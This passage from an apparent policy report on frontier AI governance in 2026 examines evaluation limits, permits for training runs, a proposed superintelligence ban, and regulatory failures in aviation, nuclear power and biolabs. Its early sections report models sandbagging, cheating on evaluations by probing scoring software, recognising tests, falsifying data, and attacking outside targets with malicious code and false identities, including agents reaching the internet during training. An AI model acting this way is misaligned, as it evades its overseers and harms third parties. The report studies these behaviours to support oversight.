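A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would probably have recorded no successes and concluded that the network was safe from this model. AISI has found in other work that raising token limits changes a model's measured ability. OpenAI calls its own results a lower bound for the same reason.

A model might even do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Nobody has shown that Astra does this without instructions. In its 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic treats uninstructed sandbagging as a possibility, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, since a model might underperform to improve its chances of release or attract less monitoring.

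Scores can also be too high because models cheat. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes a study in which AISI gave five leading models 475 test runs each. All five cheated, for example by looking up answers online or probing the scoring software. The stronger models did not cheat more often than the weaker ones, and AISI thinks the behaviour depends more on how a company trains a model than on how capable it is. This is a problem for safety frameworks because two models could reach the same ability threshold but differ greatly in how likely they are to break out of a test.

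Measuring a tendency is harder than measuring an ability, as AISI wrote in 2025, because the tester has to find out whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance. Two tests of Astra show how much the result can depend on the test conditions. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks along with a service they could attack to steal the answer. Sol attacked it in about 55% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did.

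AISI built a different trap. It simulated a difficult hacking test in which the internet seemed to have been left on by accident, much as it was at Anthropic. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went after outside targets, with methods that included slipping malicious code into open-source software and inventing false identities to win the developers' trust. When the instructions clearly ruled out using the internet, it still did so in 2 of 500. AISI reported on 28 September that Astra behaved this way more often than earlier OpenAI models. So Astra was either much better behaved than its predecessors or somewhat worse, depending on which test one looks at. (All of AISI's targets were simulated, and no real system was at risk.)

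A company that had run only the first test could truthfully have reported a perfect result. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the results of both, and it warns in its system card that zero attacks on two planted services is limited evidence about anything else.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) in 96% of cases. That figure doesn't show how often the model acted on the thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of Anthropic's own audit transcripts for the model, readings of its internal activity linked awareness of a test to an actual choice. But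 Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how those choices would have differed without that awareness.

A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than it would in real work, which would make the result too reassuring. It might also behave worse, because it believes its actions can't hurt anyone. Anthropic's Mythos 5 has already caused harm this way. Astra often considered, sometimes correctly, that AISI's environment might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected Astra's behavior.

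Apollo Research had three days to test Astra for deception and concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But it mentioned being tested in about half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting.

Government testers face the same hazard as companies. During a routine hacking evaluation at AISI, agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations, according to AISI's summary of its incident report. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* reports that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Moving the tests to an independent body may make the verdict more trustworthy, but someone still has to check that body's network.

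Monitoring during a run can catch some of what tests miss, although both AISI and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) report that newer models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026, six months before OpenAI's pause, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause training. Its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had committed the company since 2023 to stop training if a model's abilities outpaced the safeguards that the policy required. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

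Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful company stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer study the most advanced models. Anthropic also argued that a single company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against the best state hackers, without government help. Its other reason was that tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others that the danger was real. In place of the promise, Anthropic committed to publishing regular risk reports and a list of safety goals.

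Chris Painter, policy director at METR, told Time magazine that without fixed thresholds that trigger a halt, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported that the organisers cited the February decision.

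Anthropic is right that tests can be ambiguous, as the disagreement over what counts as a hardened target shows. But OpenAI faced the same ambiguity in August and treated it as a reason to stop. The argument from competition also looks weaker now, since OpenAI held back parts of its work for weeks and still released Astra within a month of the announcement. Anthropic's old policy could have required a much longer pause, though. OpenAI already knew how to isolate its machines, whereas a pause that lasts until researchers solve an open scientific problem might go on for years.

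A company can also pause without having promised to. Anthropic halted all its hacking evaluations in July, five months after it changed the policy. But the promise had given people outside the company a standard to hold Anthropic to.

This matters for laws that require a company to follow its own plan, as California's SB 53 does. Such a law makes a promise enforceable only while it remains in the plan. Under SB 53, the company may rewrite the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has also let the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

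The law may even discourage strict promises, because a company that commits to stopping at a definite point risks a penalty if it carries on, while a violation is hard to prove if the company promised only to weigh the risks. John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that AI companies had shown they could not be left to police themselves and needed meaningful outside oversight. The European Code of Practice provides some of that oversight by letting officials review a signatory's own judgement of the risks.

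Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic had each found in August 2026 that a half-trained model could attack hardened systems, and had kept training it on poorly isolated machines. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development at that level of capability, so California could have sought a penalty for breaking it. If Anthropic's framework had no such requirement, the same conduct would not have broken that part of California's law. Anthropic's argument about competition is a reason to bind all developers to the same rule, and in November OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on capability.

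## Permits to train: proposals that require consent before or during a run

Under a permit system, no developer could start a large training run without an official's consent. Sam Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency in May 2023, and senators and researchers published their own plans within months. The broadest American proposal so far is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would stop the development of advanced models until a new federal department had written rules for approving them.

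### Licensing proposals since 2023

Altman told a Senate subcommittee that an agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. One test he suggested was whether a model could copy itself and escape.

The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework that September. An independent body would license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for sensitive uses, such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test its models before release and report incidents. The framework required tests only before release, so a company could have complied without testing anything during training.

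Their later bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, has a similar gap. It would have the secretary of energy set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a comment from MIRI, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the early creation of superintelligence, calls the bill a great first step. But it objects that companies would not have to disclose anything before they begin training or use a model internally. Officials therefore couldn't be confident of knowing what a company was building until it was released.

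Markus Anderljung and colleagues came closer to proposing a permit to train in *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023). They wanted regulators to start with safety standards and add registration and reporting. One of their options for enforcing the standards was licensing, which a regulator could require for developing a frontier model as well as for releasing it. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2024 model bill, would have required permits for the largest models and had a dedicated agency issue them. The blogger thezvi lists the bill's other main provisions in *RTFB*, including hardware monitoring and emergency powers against imminent threats.

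### Inspectors during training

Another plan from 2023 aimed to prevent accidents during training, and used two compute thresholds. Runs above the lower one, the Frontier threshold, could go ahead only if government or international inspectors monitored them. The plan prohibited runs above the higher one, the Horizon threshold, unless both a supermajority of an expert board and every country in the agreement consented to an exception.

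Suppose the thresholds were 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP (both figures are invented). The familiar run of 1.2 × 10^26 would need inspectors, and a run ten times as large would be illegal without an exception. The thresholds would rise a little every day, so that capabilities did not jump when a pause ended. At 0.1% a day, they would rise by

1.001^365 − 1 ≈ 44%

a year. If researchers found a way to train the same model with less compute, the expert board could quickly vote to lower them.

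The inspectors would test the model for dangerous abilities at several points during training, using a fixed share of the run's compute. They could pause the run at any time if they saw evidence that the model was becoming too dangerous for the company's precautions. The company could then appeal for permission to continue.

This power is much more direct than the one in the FRONTIER Act, which requires a cabinet secretary to find an imminent catastrophic risk before suspending a run. An inspector at OpenAI on 27 June 2026 could have seen the same alert as the on-call staff and stopped the work that day. The inspector might have made the same mistake as the staff, but would not have been responsible for keeping the research on schedule.

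Under the plan, a developer's compute total had to include the compute used for any base model it started from and any model that had generated its training data, as far back as September 2021. A start-up that used 10^24 operations to fine-tune somebody else's model of 1.2 × 10^26 would have a total of 1.21 × 10^26 and would need inspectors. This rule prevents a company from avoiding oversight by splitting a run in two. It could also cover many small companies that adapt large open models, and there might not be enough inspectors for all of them. The plan called for inspectors with experience of frontier AI but no past or present conflict of interest with the company, which would make them harder to recruit.

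The plan assumed that models below the Frontier threshold could safely be tested after training, as long as their outputs had not yet reached people or vulnerable computer systems. Reinforcement learning often violates that condition. For example, ROME, the small Chinese agent, ran commands on cloud servers during training.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. In a release that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office cited the attack on Hugging Face and accused OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta of taking no "meaningful steps" to back up their earlier promises to stop if their models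 became unsafe. The accusation was too harsh on OpenAI, which had held back part of its work on Astra for weeks.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had established rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle" and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. The summary contains no compute threshold and does not mention a permit for each run.

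Those details come from press accounts of the bill introduced on 23 September. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), citing the sponsors' longer summary, reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would start at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

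According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would submit plans to the department before development and get final approval before public deployment. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies would also need the government's authorisation to develop these models, and that the department could order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled.

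These accounts are compatible, but they leave open how much consent a single run would need. A developer could file its plan and begin, much as under a reporting rule, if the charter covers everything the company trains, but the run would have to wait if the department has to authorise each model. The difference would matter for a model like OpenAI's internal research model, which would never come up for final approval because the company never meant to release it. The power to disconnect a system would apply to such a model either way, and it is the remedy OpenAI's agents called for in early July.

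Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations implies that a run at the bill's threshold costs about $7 million, so the pause would affect many more companies than the few at the frontier. Yet it might not stop the most dangerous work at those few. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and a pause on "development" could allow a company to keep testing models it had already trained, unless the bill treated evaluation as part of development.

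The definition of superintelligence is another difficulty. The one-page summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the same day, according to Axios, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said Astra might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly human-level ability in all areas. The summary's definition might have banned Astra permanently. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* shows that by 23 September the sponsors were describing a system that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, which leaves more room for models like Astra. Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity.

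Roll Call reports that the bill would ban systems short of superintelligence if they have "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans and modifying their own functions. Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which models build better models without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign for the department to watch for, which is far less drastic than a ban. Astra falsified data in a few of Apollo Research's tests, so a strict official could conclude that it deceives humans and is therefore banned, while a lenient one could ask OpenAI to train it to stop falsifying data.

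Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution. Tom's Guide adds that the prison terms would apply to certain decision-makers and outsiders who violated the law recklessly, and that companies could lose intellectual property and other assets. A careless training run would be a crime under such a law only if the department's rules, or the terms of the company's permission, required the precautions that the company had neglected.

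Some employees at leading AI companies endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the bill's sponsors but told Roll Call that it preferred "a more measured approach".

Both versions of the bill, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee after the November midterms, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. They will lapse when the new Congress meets in January unless they are reintroduced. Democrats will then hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the advice organisation 80,000 Hours. President Trump, who told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", could veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in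 the House and 67 in the Senate, so even with every Democrat in favour, the bill would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

### A run under a permit system

The earlier example of the careless Company B shows what officials would have to know. The company wants to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on 50,000 chips for eight weeks, and the model will practise hacking. Suppose the law requires a permit for each run and lets inspectors pause it, as in the 2023 plan.

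The company applies before training, so the official can directly examine only its preparations, not the model. Results from the model's predecessor and from smaller trial models can suggest what the new one will be able to do. The useful evidence is a map of every machine the model will be able to reach, including contractors' machines, and the names of the people authorized to stop the run at any hour. The official shouldn't rely on the map alone, since Anthropic mistakenly believed that its test machines were offline. When an inspector manages to open a public website from Company B's practice network, the official refuses the permit until the company has cut the connection.

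The company does so, and the official grants the permit on condition that the practice network has no route to the internet, that severe alerts go to both the engineer on duty and the inspector, and that the company pauses the run if an agent gets online or takes administrator control of a server. A condition that the model be "safe" would be useless, because nobody could tell whether the company had met it. To check that the pause would work, the inspector triggers a false alert at three in the morning and times the response.

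Next, the official has to decide when to test the model. Fortnightly tests would suit reinforcement learning better than tests at each doubling of compute, and continuous monitoring would be better still. If tests began at 10^25 and followed each doubling, a run at a steady pace would be tested on about days 5, 9, 19 and 37, and a last time on day 56, when training ends. The gaps between tests grow, and the last is nearly 19 days long. In May, OpenAI's agents first tried to get online and succeeded within 18 days, so the whole episode would have fitted between two tests.

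At these tests, the inspector needs a saved copy of the model and enough chips to examine it. If the law reserves 5% of the run's compute for this, the inspector has the equivalent of 2,500 chips throughout the run. Logs should come straight from the machines, because the company's summaries could leave out something important or be wrong.

Suppose an agent takes over a server in week six. The permit already requires a halt in that case, so the inspector only has to confirm that the alert is real and doesn't need to show that a catastrophe is near. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the run costs about $84 million, or $1.5 million a day, and each day of the halt costs roughly that daily amount if the chips stand idle. To restart, the company has to show that its repair works. A written description of the repair is weak evidence, since OpenAI's agents were back online about a day after its tests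 resumed in July. The evidence would be stronger if independent testers tried to get out by the same route, and by several others, and failed.

Company B might appeal, arguing that the agent never left the practice network and the inspector overreacted. The people who hear the appeal need the original logs, independent technical advice, and a short deadline, because each week costs the company more than $10 million. They also need a rule on whether the company must prove that continuing is safe or the inspector must prove that it is dangerous, because whoever has to prove their case will lose when the evidence is unclear.

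### Whether anyone can define a safe run

Critics of licensing argue that there is no accepted standard for a safe training run. Without one, an official must either refuse every application or adopt the company's judgement, in which case the permit adds official approval but no independent check.

Officials would not face this choice for many of the precautions that failed in 2026. They could check whether a practice machine can reach the internet, or whether someone answers an alert at night, without a theory of safe AI. They could approve Company A and reject Company B on those grounds without knowing how either model would behave. The objection is much stronger for a model like Astra, which can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems. Inspectors could confirm that its machines were isolated, but they could not say with any confidence how much isolation was enough. The 2023 plan had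 the same weakness, because it measured precautions against standards that were mostly unwritten.

A little arithmetic shows why officials would find it hard to improvise. A two-week halt of Company B's run costs about $21 million in idle chips. If the accident it might prevent would cost $1 billion, the halt is worthwhile when the chance of that accident is above

$21 million ÷ $1 billion = 2.1%

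This leaves out the cost of a later release, which could be much larger. No available test can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 4% chance for a particular run, so the decision will often depend on who has to produce the evidence.

A permit system puts the burden of proof on the company. If officials only had the power to suspend dangerous runs, a company could continue after an inconclusive result like Apollo Research's on Astra, because the officials would not have shown any danger. If the company needed a permit, it would have to come back with better evidence. Supporters of permits think the burden belongs with the company because it knows the most about the run and stands to profit from it. According to Roll Call, Casar complained that companies now rely on voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk, which "is not how this works in any other industry".

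The economist Jeffrey Sachs argued for licensing in an essay published by Common Dreams in autumn 2026. When a chemical plant explodes, the law can compensate the victims through insurance, bonds and special funds. These work only if someone can pay for the harm afterwards, and nobody could pay for a catastrophe that threatened humanity. Sachs concludes that only advance controls will work, including the legal authority to halt an activity before it becomes too dangerous.

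The argument is convincing for harm on that scale, but it doesn't justify a permit for every large run. The damage at Hugging Face was limited, and a court could in principle have made OpenAI pay for it. Officials would still need a way to tell which runs could end in a catastrophe, and a compute threshold is only a rough guide.

Sachs wanted to attach the licence to the company instead of to each run. No frontier developer could sell shares to the public without one, and the same requirement would apply to companies already on the stock market, such as Alphabet and Meta. The licence would require independent evaluation before deployment and an authority to pause training that no contract could override. He had a particular reason to mention contracts. Anthropic had reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. Spread evenly,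 that part comes to

0.8 × $518 billion ÷ 3,650 days ≈ $114 million a day

which Anthropic would owe whether or not it was training anything. It could use the chips to serve customers during a halt, so it would not lose the full amount, but obligations of this size make a voluntary pause less likely. Anthropic went public in November without any such licence.

In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, written soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Dean Ball accepts that the government can no longer leave AI alone but opposes a licensing agency. He argues that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one body to master. He also expects political pressure from the industry and its opponents, and thinks a licensing regime would concentrate too much power over a basic technology. He would rather have private organisations check whether companies'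 claims about their safeguards are true.

The problem of scope is easier to solve than he suggests if the permit covers only how a company conducts a run. An inspector who checks networks, alerts and shutdown procedures does not have to judge every way customers might later misuse the model. However, if inspectors only check a company's claims, the company is free to promise very little.

His concern about power is harder to dismiss, as the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 suggest. A department that issued permits could punish a company that had quarrelled with the administration by delaying its applications. It could also be too lax. The president can normally replace the head of a cabinet department, and a president who wanted to encourage superintelligence could appoint someone who approved everything. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the board of scientific experts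 would only advise. Sachs also wrote that licensing must not become a way for a government to extract favours, including unrestricted military access to models. Published conditions, written reasons and a quick appeal would reduce the risk of unfair refusals, but they would do little about an official who approves too readily, because a company that gets its permit has no reason to appeal.

Permits could also protect the largest companies from competition. An application that takes ten people three months is a minor expense for OpenAI but a serious one for a start-up planning a $7 million run. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill might protect them more. If existing products stayed on sale while nobody could train a rival above 10^25 FLOP, the companies ahead on the first day would keep their lead until the pause ended. A higher threshold would spare most newcomers but also exempt more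 of the models the sponsors worry about.

Foreign competitors are a separate problem. Some people, including in the tech industry, have told Casar that they oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains draft text for an agreement that could postpone superintelligence for decades. Sachs argues that such an agreement would be verifiable, because the most advanced chips come from a handful of factories and frontier training needs huge data centres. But after meeting President Xi Jinping in September, Trump agreed only to a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

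### Shared limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, the limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. This resembles a permit required partway through development, but it would rest on an agreement between companies, whereas decisions by the agency Altman asked for in 2023 would have had the force of law.

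OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring the limits by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the tokens that actually follow had probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

For three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

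Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a trigger for closer scrutiny. If a company finds a more efficient way to train, it will get a lower perplexity from the same number of operations, so perplexity would reflect progress that a compute threshold misses. It also takes little compute to calculate on saved copies of a model while training continues.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A company could choose a test text that its model predicts badly, or deliberately make a capable model's predictions a little worse. An agreement could address the first problem by having an outside body keep the test passages secret.

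Kaplan's other objection is harder to answer. He warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company close to the limit could stop pre-training and use its chips for reinforcement learning instead, so the limit would encourage the stage of training in which models run commands on real machines. OpenAI's internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol might well have had similar perplexities, since they were comparable in scale, yet the research model did most of the hacking in July.

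## Accidents at licensed operators in aviation, nuclear power and pathogen research

Casar complained that no other industry relies on companies' own tolerance for risk. Aircraft makers, nuclear power plants and laboratories that handle dangerous germs, for example, need approval from a federal agency, which can inspect their work and withdraw the approval. But Boeing, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and the Army's Dugway laboratory in Utah all had that approval when they made some of the worst safety mistakes of recent decades. Their regulators had known them for years, much as officials in 2026 knew OpenAI and Anthropic.

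### What Boeing did not tell its regulator

The 737 MAX is an updated version of a plane that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified in 1967. Its larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added MCAS, software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single external sensor. The FAA certified the design in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed into the sea. Less than five months later, MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines plane in the same way. The two crashes killed 346 people.

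The FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on the agency's behalf. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the authorised employees knew about the session. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no rule required Boeing to share the result.

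In 2013, an authorised employee at Boeing agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an older system, because calling it new might have led to more certification work and pilot training. In 2015, another asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they felt undue pressure. Unlike these employees, the licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would work for an organisation separate from the developer, although the developer would probably pay them.

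In March 2016, Boeing made MCAS more powerful. Hours later it asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know about the change. *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) says Boeing sent the FAA no documents detailing the change. The agency's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not. In May 2026, OpenAI had a similar information gap between the team that saw agents online and the leaders responsible for incidents.

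Much of this was within the rules. A 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. That process was badly suited to adding new technology to an old model. The Columbian reported that the FAA relied on the manufacturer to say which changes were significant. A training permit could fail in the same way. If a company gives its agents new tools after an official has approved its plan, someone at the company decides whether the change is significant enough to report.

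The FAA had the power to ground the 737 MAX after the first crash, but instead told airlines how pilots should respond if the nose kept dropping. In a December 2018 risk analysis, the agency estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

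### Twenty months on the ground

The grounding shifted the burden of proof to Boeing, which had to show that its repairs worked before the plane could return to service. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists seven safety issues that played a role in the crashes. The agency audited Boeing's development of the new software, tested the software with crews from four airlines, and flew the modified plane. A board of experts who had not worked on the original certification reviewed Boeing's changes. The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020.

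The FAA also took back Boeing's authority to certify individual MAX planes as fit to fly. The agency said it would keep that authority until it was confident in Boeing's quality control and production, according to Business Jet Traveler. Even the FAA's review of the MAX was not fully independent. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

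In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems that, like MCAS, act without a pilot's command. The act also gives the FAA a say in which of a manufacturer's employees may act on the agency's behalf, and forbids the manufacturer's managers to interfere with them. The FAA has since used an outside review board for Boeing's 777X, according to a guide from Union College. But the Transportation Department's inspector general still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open, including one to update the rule on adding new technology to old models.

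In January 2024, a panel blew off a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died, and the FAA grounded 171 planes the next day, acting much faster than it had after the first MAX crash in 2018. But Boeing had delivered the plane without the bolts that should have held the panel in place, so the reforms that followed the earlier crashes had not fixed its manufacturing.

### Inspectors on site at Davis-Besse

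The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses American reactors and keeps inspectors at every operating plant. In March 2002, the owner of Davis-Besse found a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of its reactor vessel. Acid in the cooling water had leaked from cracked tubes and eaten through about six inches of steel over at least four years. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held the water in, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining and the backup systems had failed, the reactor core would probably have melted.

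GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, describes warning signs that the on-site inspectors had seen, including the amount of cooling water the plant was losing without a known cause.

| Leak | Gallons per minute |
|---|---|
| Usual level before mid-1998 | 0.06 or less |
| Peak from mid-1998, mostly from a faulty valve | up to 0.8 |
| After the owner repaired the valve in 1999 | 0.15 to 0.25 |
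| Leak that caused the hole, as the owner later estimated | 0.025 |
| NRC limit | 1 |

The leakage limit was 40 times the size of the leak that did the damage. The NRC could see that total leakage had not returned to normal after the repair, but did not investigate because it was still far below the limit.

The plant's air coolers had seldom needed cleaning, but between late 1998 and May 2001 they needed it 28 times because acid kept collecting on them. Filters clogged with acid and rust. An NRC inspection report called the problem a "distraction to plant personnel". A plant official said he had shown one of the inspectors photographs of rust on the reactor lid. The inspector did not remember them, but said he would not have thought them significant. The NRC had known about this kind of corrosion for decades, but had not taught its inspectors what to look for. It also rated the owner, FirstEnergy,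 a "good performer", which meant fewer inspections. An inspector at a famous AI company could easily overlook an unfamiliar warning sign and trust the company's reputation.

### The shutdown order that the NRC did not send

In 2001, after dangerous cracks were found in the same kind of tubes at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, the NRC asked the operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their tubes by 31 December. An inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refuelled Davis-Besse at the end of March.

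In September, NRC staff concluded that the plant met only one of five safety principles, and the agency drafted an order to shut it down. But the NRC thought it needed direct proof of a leak, which nobody could get while the reactor was running. It accepted FirstEnergy's late-November offer to shut down by 16 February and, until then, run the reactor slightly cooler with a named operator ready to start emergency cooling.

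GAO could not judge whether this decision was reasonable, because the NRC had not properly recorded its reasons. The NRC's own risk estimate was above the level it normally accepted, and GAO's consultants thought the estimate was so uncertain that it was of questionable value.

Investigators also disagreed about the motive. According to ENR, the NRC's inspector general reported that staff had allowed the delay largely because a shutdown would hurt the owner financially. The agency's chairman replied in *Report on NRC’s Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* (Meserve, 2003) that one of the five findings was partly correct and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading".

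In 2006, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC to win the delay. That partly excuses the NRC, but the agency had other evidence, since all six of the other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked tubes and leaks.

In its 28-year history, the NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987, after finding control-room staff asleep. It is much easier to prove that an operator was asleep than to prove that there is a leak under insulation. This favours AI permit conditions that an inspector can check directly.

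### Live anthrax in the post

Dugway grew anthrax for research on defending troops against biological weapons. It also supplied other laboratories with spores that it had treated with gamma radiation to kill them. In May 2015, a commercial laboratory in Maryland found that some of these spores were still alive.

According to GAO, Dugway had made 575 shipments of live anthrax since 2004 to 194 laboratories and contractors, 88 of them primary recipients and 106 secondary. U.S. Army investigators reported that the samples came from 17 batches and had reached all 50 states and nine foreign countries. Nobody fell ill, but 31 workers received antibiotics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army says failures in leadership at biodefense lab led to mishandled anthrax* (2016).

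Dugway was part of the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates the possession, use and transfer of the most dangerous germs. The programme oversaw 276 laboratories and carried out 181 inspections in 2016, according to a U.S. House of Representatives hearing. Its rules applied only to live germs, and Dugway's own test decided whether its spores counted as live. If the test found no survivors, the laboratory could send the spores by ordinary courier.

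That test was weak. CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors* calls the failure to detect live spores after irradiation the crucial misstep. Suppose ten spores survive in a batch and the laboratory tests 5% of the liquid (both figures are invented). The chance that the test misses all ten is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

With 90 survivors, the chance of a miss falls to about 1%, so such a test detects a large failure but often misses a small one. More than half of the batches in Dugway's inventory turned out to contain live anthrax, according to U.S. Forces Korea's *Work Vows DoD's Live Anthrax Incident 'Will Never Happen Again'* (2015).

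According to Inside Defense, a Pentagon review found that staff seemed to have followed their written procedures correctly but that the procedures were deficient. An inspector who only compared the work with the procedures would have found little wrong. The same problem arises under a law that requires an AI company to follow a safety framework it wrote itself.

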